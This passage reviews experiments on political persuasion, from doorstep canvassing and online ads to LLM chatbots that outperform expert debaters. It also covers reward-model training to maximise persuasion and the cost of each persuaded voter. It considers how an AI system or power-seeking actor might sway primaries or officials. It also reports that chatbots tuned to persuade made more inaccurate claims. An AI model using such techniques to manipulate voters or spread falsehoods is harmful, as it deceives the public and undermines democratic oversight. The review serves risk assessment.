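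Kalla and Broockman's short brief for campaigners, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, reports the gains from this kind of testing. In one state, Working America gained an additional 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with choosing voters from polls, experience and intuition. In a Senate race in another state, it gained an additional 9.3.

These gains are relative to poorly chosen visits, and may come partly from skipping people whom the message would have driven away. The evidence that the targeted visits themselves won votes is weaker. It comes from the two studies without randomisation, whose four estimates averaged about 0.9 points, with an interval from roughly −1 to 3. Only one, for the presidential race in Ohio, was clearly above zero. Kalla and Broockman warn that all of these exceptions could be flukes.

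If the gains are real, they came from experiments that showed which voters to leave alone as well as which to visit. Working America didn't have to explain why Black and white voters would respond differently or predict how any individual would react. An AI system that could run thousands of such trials would have an advantage here, but it would still need enough people to talk to before election day and a message that some of them hadn't already considered.

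### Advertising on screens

Only a few of the 49 studies covered television or online advertising, where campaigns spend much of their money. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed a new sample of Americans one or two current political advertisements or a car insurance commercial. Large majorities of those assigned to political advertisements remembered seeing one, so weak effects are unlikely to be due to people not noticing the advertisements.

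The advertisements moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, and the second effect isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. A small average could hide large effects in opposite directions, for instance if an attack on Donald Trump repelled Democrats and energised Republicans. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of such differences between parties, between attacks and positive messages, between swing states and other states, or between the primaries and the general election.

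The effects may not have been uniform. The true effects on voting intentions seemed to vary between experiments with a standard deviation of about 2 points, almost three times the average effect, although chance could produce a spread like that. The later *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects eight errors without changing any conclusion, reports that one of the four tests of whether effects were the same did find clear differences.

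If the 2-point spread were real and roughly bell-shaped, the best of the 49 advertisements would move people who watched it by about 5 points. A weekly experiment of 1,000 or 2,000 people is far too small to identify that advertisement reliably, but a larger testing programme might be able to. Campaigns already run such programmes. Hewitt et al. (2024) obtained the archive of Swayable, a company whose experiments covered every Senate race that a leading forecaster rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022.

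Survey experiments of this kind usually test one or two viewings. Field trials often test small doses too, and the pollster Mark Mellman compared them to giving one group a single potato chip and then checking everybody's health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on online advertisements against Trump and for Joe Biden in five swing states. It withheld the advertisements from a random group of voters. The other voters whom it matched to social media accounts were shown them an average of 754 times each.

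Ballots are secret, but public records show who voted, so the researchers could measure turnout for two million people without a survey. The campaign changed overall turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people a statistical model classified as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference between the two effects was barely statistically significant.

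Facebook could match only about 60% of the voters Acronym meant to reach, so the difference among people who saw the advertisements may have been closer to 1.2 points. The analysis also left out everyone over 55, because Acronym had lost part of its record of whom it had targeted. The trial couldn't show whether any voters switched candidates.

A study of the same election did measure vote choice. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta. For the last six weeks of the campaign, Meta replaced every political advertisement in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with non-political ones. The trial had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The average Facebook user in the control group saw political advertisements 132 times in those weeks.

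Removing all political advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations, opinions of Trump or votes. For another group of Facebook users, the researchers removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data about individuals. Trump's vote seemed to rise in that group, as it would if the targeted advertisements had been helping Biden. But removing all the advertisements didn't have this effect, and the rise wasn't statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

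Allcott and colleagues can rule out effects on Trump's margin of more than 2.7 votes per 100 people. Their paper gives the limit as "0.027 percentage points", but its vote variable runs from −1 for Biden to 1 for Trump, so the limit must be a hundred times larger.

They also estimate that Facebook advertisements gained the party whose supporters saw them 2 votes of margin per 100 users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. On Kalla and Broockman's scale, where each person who switches counts once, that would be 1 point, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.1. The result is compatible with no effect and also with one large enough to decide many close elections.

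Persuasion was not the campaigns' main aim. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's advertisements, and independents saw the fewest advertisements overall. Fundraising accounted for 46% of the presidential advertisements and persuasion for 26%. The study is good evidence of what social media advertising did in 2020, but weaker evidence of what someone could do with the same platforms by trying to change opponents' minds.

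### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Kalla and Broockman also found the best-known exception to these small and short-lived effects. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested a method that campaigners call *deep canvassing*, which the Los Angeles LGBT Center had developed after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. The canvasser holds a two-way conversation instead of delivering a list of arguments, and encourages the voter to imagine the situation from another person's point of view.

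The trial took place in Miami neighbourhoods that had supported an earlier ballot measure against gay rights, as Scientific American reported. Fifty-six canvassers, some of them transgender, talked with 501 voters. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and a comparison group talked about recycling instead. According to PBS's *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* (2016), about one voter in ten became more accepting of transgender people. The change was still present three months later. Chipman (2016), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the conversations also increased support for laws against discrimination.

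The finding drew particular attention because of an earlier scandal. In late 2014 the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reporting that similar conversations had changed views on same-sex marriage. Broockman and Kalla helped expose the data as fraudulent, and the journal retracted the study. In a 2016 Retraction Watch interview, *Science advances incrementally*, they pointed out that the retraction left the original idea unproven but did not disprove it. Their own trial supports the idea, but it included only 501 voters, so its estimate is much less precise than the pooled results on candidates.

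These conversations had lasting effects and Working America's didn't, even though both groups of canvassers talked to people face to face at their doors. The difference in method could explain this, but so could the difference in subject. Few voters in Miami could take their view of a transgender neighbour from a party label, and they were probably not hearing both sides of the question on the news every evening. A fair comparison would use the same method on attitudes to a minority and on the choice between two presidential candidates in the final weeks of a campaign. Without that comparison, the deep canvassing results show that a short conversation can change a prejudice for months, but they are weak evidence that one can change an election result.

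The effect of a conversation also depends on how much people would have to give up to change their minds. A voter gives up very little by becoming warmer towards a group of strangers, but voting against their party because of a single argument can mean giving up positions on taxes, abortion and much else. A persuader who wants power usually needs the second kind of change.

### What an average of zero leaves open

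Each trial compares people who received the message being tested with people in the same election who did not. Both groups also saw the news, heard from friends and received messages from other campaigns, so the trial measures the effect of adding one more contact or one more advertising programme.

Kalla and Broockman note that the two sides cancelling each other out, a common explanation for small campaign effects, can't explain the zeros here. An opponent doesn't know who is in the treatment group and so can't reply to those people alone. Competing visits are also an unlikely explanation, since most voters in their studies received no other persuasive visit. But the trials can't show what would happen if one side controlled most of what voters heard. The assistant bot that Barnes imagined, which selects and summarises its users' news, would change the information environment that these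 experiments hold constant.

Experiments also struggle to detect effects that would be large enough to matter. In a simple trial where voters are evenly split, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the true effect as a share of voters, 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance, 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of meeting it, and 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split vote. For an effect of half a percentage point, $d$ is 0.005 and each group needs about 157,000 people. For an effect of 0.13 points, each group needs about 2.3 million. Asking people about their views beforehand reduces these numbers considerably, but a single survey of voters will rarely be large enough. This is why the average over many trials is more informative than any one of them.

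Even with that average effect, persuasion could still decide a close election. Suppose a campaign contacts all 30 million voters in a country and persuades 0.55% of them to switch, which is the top of Kalla and Broockman's interval. This changes the margin between the candidates by 330,000 votes, or 1.1 percentage points. At their best guess of 0.13%, the change is 78,000 votes. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale press article, Coppock likewise said that the small effects in his experiments could decide a close election. However, an actor who depends on such effects needs to reach nearly every voter.

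Repeated contact might have a larger effect. Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect could add up, and they propose randomising entire campaign strategies to test this. Acronym's eight-month advertising campaign comes closest to such a test, and it produced differences in turnout of less than a percentage point. This is evidence against a large cumulative effect, but only for one kind of advertising in an election where voters were already hearing about both candidates constantly.

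The estimate of zero applies to choosing between a Democrat and a Republican, and other decisions seem easier to influence. In votes on ballot measures, such as proposals to change a state's tax or labour laws, campaign contact changed the vote among the people it reached by an average of 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries, the average was 4.5 points, but with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear, which is true of some individual trials but too strong for the pooled estimate.

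In one of the North Carolina experiments, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left flyers about two other contests. The flyers raised support by about 9 points in a state Supreme Court race, where the ballot didn't show candidates' parties, and by about 4 points in the race for governor, where it did show them. This fits the theory that party labels protect voters from persuasion. However, the difference between the two effects could be due to chance, and some people may have filled in the survey with the flyer in front of them.

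Campaigns can also win without changing anyone's mind. Kalla and Broockman estimate that Working America's canvassers would have gained more votes in the 2016 general election by getting existing supporters to the polls than by trying to persuade opponents. The experiments also do not measure the effects of a candidate's positions, media coverage of the campaign or the campaign's overall message. An AI system might do more for a candidate by choosing popular positions than by contacting voters.

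All of these trials used human canvassers or human-written advertisements, so they set no upper limit on what a more persuasive speaker, such as a language model, could do.

Primaries may be the most useful elections for an actor seeking power to target. They attract fewer voters than general elections, so a given number of converts makes a larger difference, and voters can't rely on party labels to choose between candidates. Kalla and Broockman suggest that interest groups may find it more feasible to threaten officeholders with spending in primaries than in general elections. An actor able to shift the primary vote by a few points could make a similar threat, and officeholders might give way without being persuaded.

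## Controlled experiments with language models

Since 2024, researchers have measured how much conversations with language models change people's minds. Nearly all of these studies are survey experiments, so they don't show how many people would agree to talk to a chatbot.

In an early experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that people who discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model believed it less afterwards, and still believed it less two months later. This was the longest follow-up of an AI conversation until Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people in their comparison of AI with expert persuaders. Costello and others have since reported the reverse effect in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

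### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study so far, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested persuasion on ordinary political questions. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

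Much of this effect didn't depend on conversation. When participants only read a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, their opinions moved by 6.1 points. A conversation with the same model added another 2.9, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. The newer GPT-4.5 gave a similar result. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may not conflict, because a difference of three points is hard to detect without a very large sample.

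Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a persuasive effect only 1.6 points larger. If larger models were much more persuasive, the advantage would go to whoever could afford to build them. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. They were probably the same size, so the difference probably came from post-training, the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

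The researchers also trained models to persuade. First, having models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round produced no clear gain. The researchers then used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model*, a second AI that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models but 0.6 points to the effect of commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

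In the preprint of the study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models, and developers' safeguards on those models can't prevent this.

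These results are a small test of Barnes's idea that persuasion should be easy to train because feedback comes quickly. The training worked, but the gains were modest. The reward model was trained on roughly 0.2% as many conversations as the 30 million Barnes imagined buying, so a larger effort might achieve more.

Instructions mattered about as much as training. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to imitate deep canvassing was less effective than that basic instruction, even though deep canvassing had worked in door-to-door conversations in Miami. Using personal data about the participant added less than half a point. Salvi and others also studied the use of personal data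 in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*.

To find out why facts helped, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

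The additional claims were less reliable. Across the whole study, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims as accurate. For GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. To test whether falsehoods persuade better than truths, the researchers told one model to make information up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of producing so many claims.

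Finally, the researchers estimated that an AI that combined the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personal data would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Candidates in three elections

Field trials found that campaign contact rarely changes which presidential candidate Americans prefer. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could do better. About two months before the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the other person's views.

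The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. The effects were larger in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* puts them at about ten points among voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate.

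The smaller American effect fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation that late campaign contact fails because voters have already heard most of what anyone could tell them. But the three countries also differ in their parties, candidates and political divisions, so the comparison can't show that this is the reason. A shift of 3.9 points on this scale also doesn't mean that four voters in a hundred changed sides.

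The pro-Harris effect was roughly four times that of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The comparison is loose because the advertisements were tested in separate experiments with different participants.

Lin and colleagues also found that facts were persuasive. Nature Asia (2025) reports that arguments about policy moved people more than arguments about a candidate's character, and that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the *Science* paper, told AIhub that even accurate claims can mislead by omission (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, so the chatbots' influence didn't depend on hiding their purpose. It is unclear whether voters outside an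 experiment would respond the same way.

### Chatbots compared with a campaign video

Comparing chatbots directly with advertisements requires randomly assigning people from the same sample to one or the other. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did this in August 2025 for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, as part of two experiments with 19,145 Americans in total. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video in which a person argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched a non-political video.

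The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the human video, and all four chatbots outperformed it. In their 2025 study with an older model, Chen, Kalla and other researchers had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

Participants spent different amounts of time on the two kinds of persuasion. The chatbot wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns, while a person speaking at ordinary speed says about 150 words a minute. The experiment shows that the chatbot changed more minds among people who spent the time each medium required, but not that it was more persuasive per minute or per word.

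The researchers meant to repeat the comparison with arguments against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjustment lowered the human effect from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots were more persuasive either way, by 7.7 points with the adjustment and 3.9 without it.

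Another experiment in November 2025 randomly assigned 6,157 people to a control group or a chatbot that argued against their existing view. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model overall in both experiments, and xAI's Grok was the least. The models moved people more when arguing for the two policies than against them, but these were different groups of people, and opponents of the policies may have been easier to persuade.

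Chen and colleagues gave the chatbots the fact-focused instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, word for word. Surprisingly, they found no overall advantage over simply asking the chatbots to persuade. In the second experiment, the instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, although Claude's gain in the first experiment was less than a point and could easily be chance.

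They suggest that the results may differ because they tested newer models. This is plausible, since an instruction to use facts can't add much if a model already supplies them, but it would only explain why the instruction stopped helping, not why it made GPT-5 less persuasive. When an AI rated the conversations, GPT-5 without the instruction stood out for urging people to take action, such as calling a representative. These appeals were associated with larger shifts in opinion, so the instruction may have reduced persuasion by crowding them out. But the shifts could also have led to the appeals, if the chatbot made them mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

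They also suggest that when Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts by forbidding their chatbots to use any, the ban may have made the chatbots worse in general. This can't explain the conflict with the *Science* paper, where the researchers added an instruction to use facts, as Chen and colleagues did.

The findings may conflict partly because the teams measured different things. Chen and colleagues found no clear association between persuasion and naming sources or quoting figures, but their ratings didn't cover the number of claims, and a chatbot can make many checkable claims without citing a source. The number of claims may therefore still matter, even though telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

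### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, a stronger test than comparing it with a short campaign video. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 people talked by text to either a human or an AI without being told which. The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers.

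The debaters had good conditions by the standards of such experiments. They chose which issues to argue, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations and competed for bonuses of £1,000. In the same experiment, the AI still moved opinions 6.0 points more than they did. No human persuader did better than the AI, and skill varied surprisingly little within each group. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

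Because debaters might be better at winning over judges than at changing strangers' minds, the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with strangers. The canvassers received the issues a week in advance and were paid £140 an hour. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI moved opinions by 5.9 points more than they did (interval 4.3 to 7.5).

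Debaters who returned for the second experiment got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. This training narrowed the gap, but they still finished 4.1 points behind.

The AI's main advantage was speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to send 54 words. Some of the experiment's rules widened this gap by preventing the debaters from pasting in prepared text or typing before their partner had replied. To see how much speed and length mattered, the researchers ran a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and write messages as short as the debaters'.

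Models don't follow instructions about length precisely, so the researchers corrected the target every day. On day $t$ they told the model to aim for

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

words per message, where $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ the model's average so far and $p_t$ the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the debaters' average was 51 words and the model had averaged 57 halfway through, its new target was 45. The shorter messages later on would then cancel out the longer ones before them.

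Limiting the AI to human length and speed made it 4.2 points less persuasive, though it still moved opinions by roughly 10 points. This made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were some of the best-prepared human arguers anyone has tested. The full version's advantage over them therefore came from being able to write much more.

### Why more text persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason is *claim density*, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 conditions, each a group of humans or a version of the AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effects. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was statistically indistinguishable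 from zero.

The participants' own ratings are consistent with this result. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it by only six or seven. They also found the slower AI more human, but this evidently didn't make up for the missing arguments.

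Additional claims seem to have diminishing returns. At the *Science* study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed. The 2026 analysis also uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 has the same expected effect as going from 20 to 40. If that pattern continues, an AI won't become overwhelmingly persuasive by writing still more.

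The evidence for claim density is good but indirect. The restriction changed the AI's speed, the length of its messages and its number of claims at the same time. The 89% figure describes differences between 13 group averages, so it is only weak evidence about differences between individuals. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but nobody has yet varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant.

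The researchers suggest several reasons why claims might persuade. Each claim might add a little to the case. Or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, an AI that can't predict which argument will work on someone could partly make up for this by offering many. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This effect would probably be weaker on a decision-maker whose staff check each argument.

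Without such checks, people were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had made things up (0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

### Giving money and signing petitions

The results so far concern stated opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked with the AI, talked with one of 18 canvassers, or discussed something non-political with a chatbot. The canvassers knew this work well, as their firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

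The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger sums from those who gave. These estimates are fairly imprecise because the control group had only 341 people, but the 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers has an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total, and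 conversations lasted about seven minutes.

The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Support for the petitions rose much less, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. The researchers' explanation is that the chatbots mostly got people to act on a view they already held. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who had already supported the petition, while the effect on opinions was concentrated among those who hadn't.

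The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions tried in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies to compare, the 95% intervals are wide, from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

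How much people said they had learned is better evidence. In the first experiment, it correlated closely with the effect on opinions (0.87) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15). In the second, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others, so the choice of strategy mattered less than having the conversation at all.

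Claim density may therefore explain how AI changes people's minds but not how it gets them to act. That weakens any forecast of AI's political power that relies on opinion experiments alone. An actor on the aggregate route could gain more by mobilising existing supporters than by converting opponents, as Kalla and Broockman estimated for Working America's canvassers. On the targeted route, an official who privately agrees with a proposal but hasn't acted on it may be easier to move than one who opposes it, though an official's decision to sign an order is very different from a person's decision to sign a petition.

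### How quickly the effects fade

Several teams have questioned their participants again later.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect on opinions that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | More than a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | About 14% |

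The bottom row comes from the follow-up in September 2026, in which 2,782 participants from the three policy experiments rated the same proposals again. The human persuaders' effect had been 7.3 points immediately after the conversation but was no longer detectable. The AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

Put together, these figures suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If a constant share $r$ of the effect survived each month, the share left after $m$ months would be

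$$\text{share remaining} = r^{\,m}$$

With $r = 0.39$, the middle of the one-month range in the *Science* study, less than 1% of the effect would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The follow-up found that about 14% remained at a median of ten months. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and proposals. Still, the result would fit a pattern in which the conversation lastingly changed the minds of a small group of people, while a much larger group drifted back to their earlier views.

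About four and a half months after their conversation, participants in the charity experiment received another £1 and again decided how much of it to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The charity still received the money donated in the original experiment.

Repeated conversations might prevent the decay. Barnes, for example, describes an AI companion that talks to its users every day. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. Nobody has tested it, so we don't know whether ten conversations have ten times the effect of one or hardly any more than one.

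### How far the results reach

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers from online survey panels, so the effects are probably larger than they would be among voters at home. AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so it probably doesn't depend on an unusual mix of ages or political views. But everyone in those subgroups had chosen to join the study.

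All the chatbots communicated in writing, which favours a machine that can produce 300 words in a second. Speech would remove much of that advantage, because people can listen to only so many words a minute. A human speaking in person can also draw on voice, face and reputation. The researchers cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, which suggests that these advantages may matter less than one might expect. No one has yet repeated the contest between AI and experts face to face.

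Each participant also heard from one persuader at a time, with nobody arguing the other side, whereas voters in an election hear from at least two. If both sides used equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that build the models, because they could decide which positions their models will argue for. They also raise the more hopeful possibility that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents.

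The stakes were also low, since participants rated policies they had no power over, signed petitions or gave away part of a pound. None of the experiments set out to recruit ministers, generals or company executives, and none asked anyone to make a decision they would later have to answer for. Decision-makers like these usually know more about the subject than the public does, have staff who can check claims, and may lose their jobs over a bad decision. These differences probably make them harder to persuade, but the experiments can't show by how much.

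The persuaders and participants in the expert comparison were also strangers to each other. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. A minister hears from people like that every day, so an AI trying to change the minister's mind would be competing with old allies and long-serving advisers.

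## From one conversation to a population: reach and cost

Researchers paid almost all participants in the chatbot experiments. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it would be hard to get that much attention outside a paid survey. A campaign has to find its own audience, and so does an AI system trying to influence an election, unless voters already use it.

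In a 2025 study, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, Chen and colleagues measured what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot. They combined this with the lasting effect of the conversation to estimate the cost of persuading one voter.

### Chatbots and videos in the same survey

The study began with two survey experiments totaling 10,417 participants. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Other participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case from his own experience. The researchers chose this video because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. A control group watched an unrelated video.

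The chatbot and the teacher did equally well. On the five-step scale, their effects differed by less than 0.02 steps, both immediately and five weeks later. The chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human, and this made no detectable difference. A law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI may therefore do little to make them less persuasive.

The second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and three policies, one of them a conservative position on the minimum wage. Across the three policies, the advertisements and the chatbot raised the share of supporters by almost exactly the same amount. On the five-step scale, the advertisements did better by 0.06 steps.

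This parity ended with the newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper, which were more persuasive than a campaign video. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much as the earlier ones, which may partly explain their advantage if making more claims increases persuasion.

### What a persuaded voter costs

The cost model has three parts:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{c}{e \times s}$$

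Here $c$ is the cost of one contact, $e$ is the lasting effect in the survey experiment, and $s$ is the share of that effect that survives outside the survey. Chen and colleagues set $e$ at 5 percentage points for both methods, based on the gain in support for the fee policy that remained after five weeks.

The estimate for videos uses a price of $50 per thousand showings of an unskippable YouTube advertisement, or five cents each. It assumes that only 1% of the survey effect would survive, the lowest of the 12 experts' guesses. Dividing the $0.05 price by the surviving effect (0.05 × 0.01) gives $100 per persuaded voter.

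To find the cost of a conversation, they recruited people in three ways:

- They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote to it at least once. With five cents of computing per conversation, each cost $3.68.
- They then offered $1 to anyone who talked to the chatbot. This cost $96.35 in advertising and $168 in gift cards, and produced 102 conversations at $2.64 each.
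- On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost about $2.39.

They assumed that the whole survey effect would survive in these conversations, so $s$ was 100%. The table adds some other assumptions to theirs.

| Method | Cost per contact | Share of survey effect that survives | Lasting effect per contact (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
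| YouTube advertisement, lowest expert guess | $0.05 | 1% | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, median expert guess | $0.05 | 14% | 0.7 | $7 |
| YouTube advertisement, highest expert guess | $0.05 | 60% | 3 | $1.67 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 100% | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 100% | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 40% | 2 | $120 |
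| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 10% | 0.5 | $478 |

The published comparison, $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for advertisements, therefore depends on applying the largest available discount to the effect of advertisements and none to that of chatbots. At the experts' median guess, advertisements cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than chatbots. Showing an advertisement once costs five cents and a Prolific conversation costs $2.39, so advertisements would be about 48 times cheaper if both methods kept the same share of their effect. Even if chatbots kept all of their effect, advertisements would need to keep only about 2% of theirs to cost less per persuaded voter.

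Chen and colleagues chose 1% because real campaigns often have minimal effects and because experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. Both are good reasons for caution about advertisements, but the first also applies to chatbots, because the near-zero average effect of campaign contact includes doorstep conversations. A conversation might plausibly keep a larger share of its effect than an advertisement, since people have to pay attention to take part in one, but it is unclear whether that share would be fifty times larger. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect because, judging from the transcripts, people on Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta.

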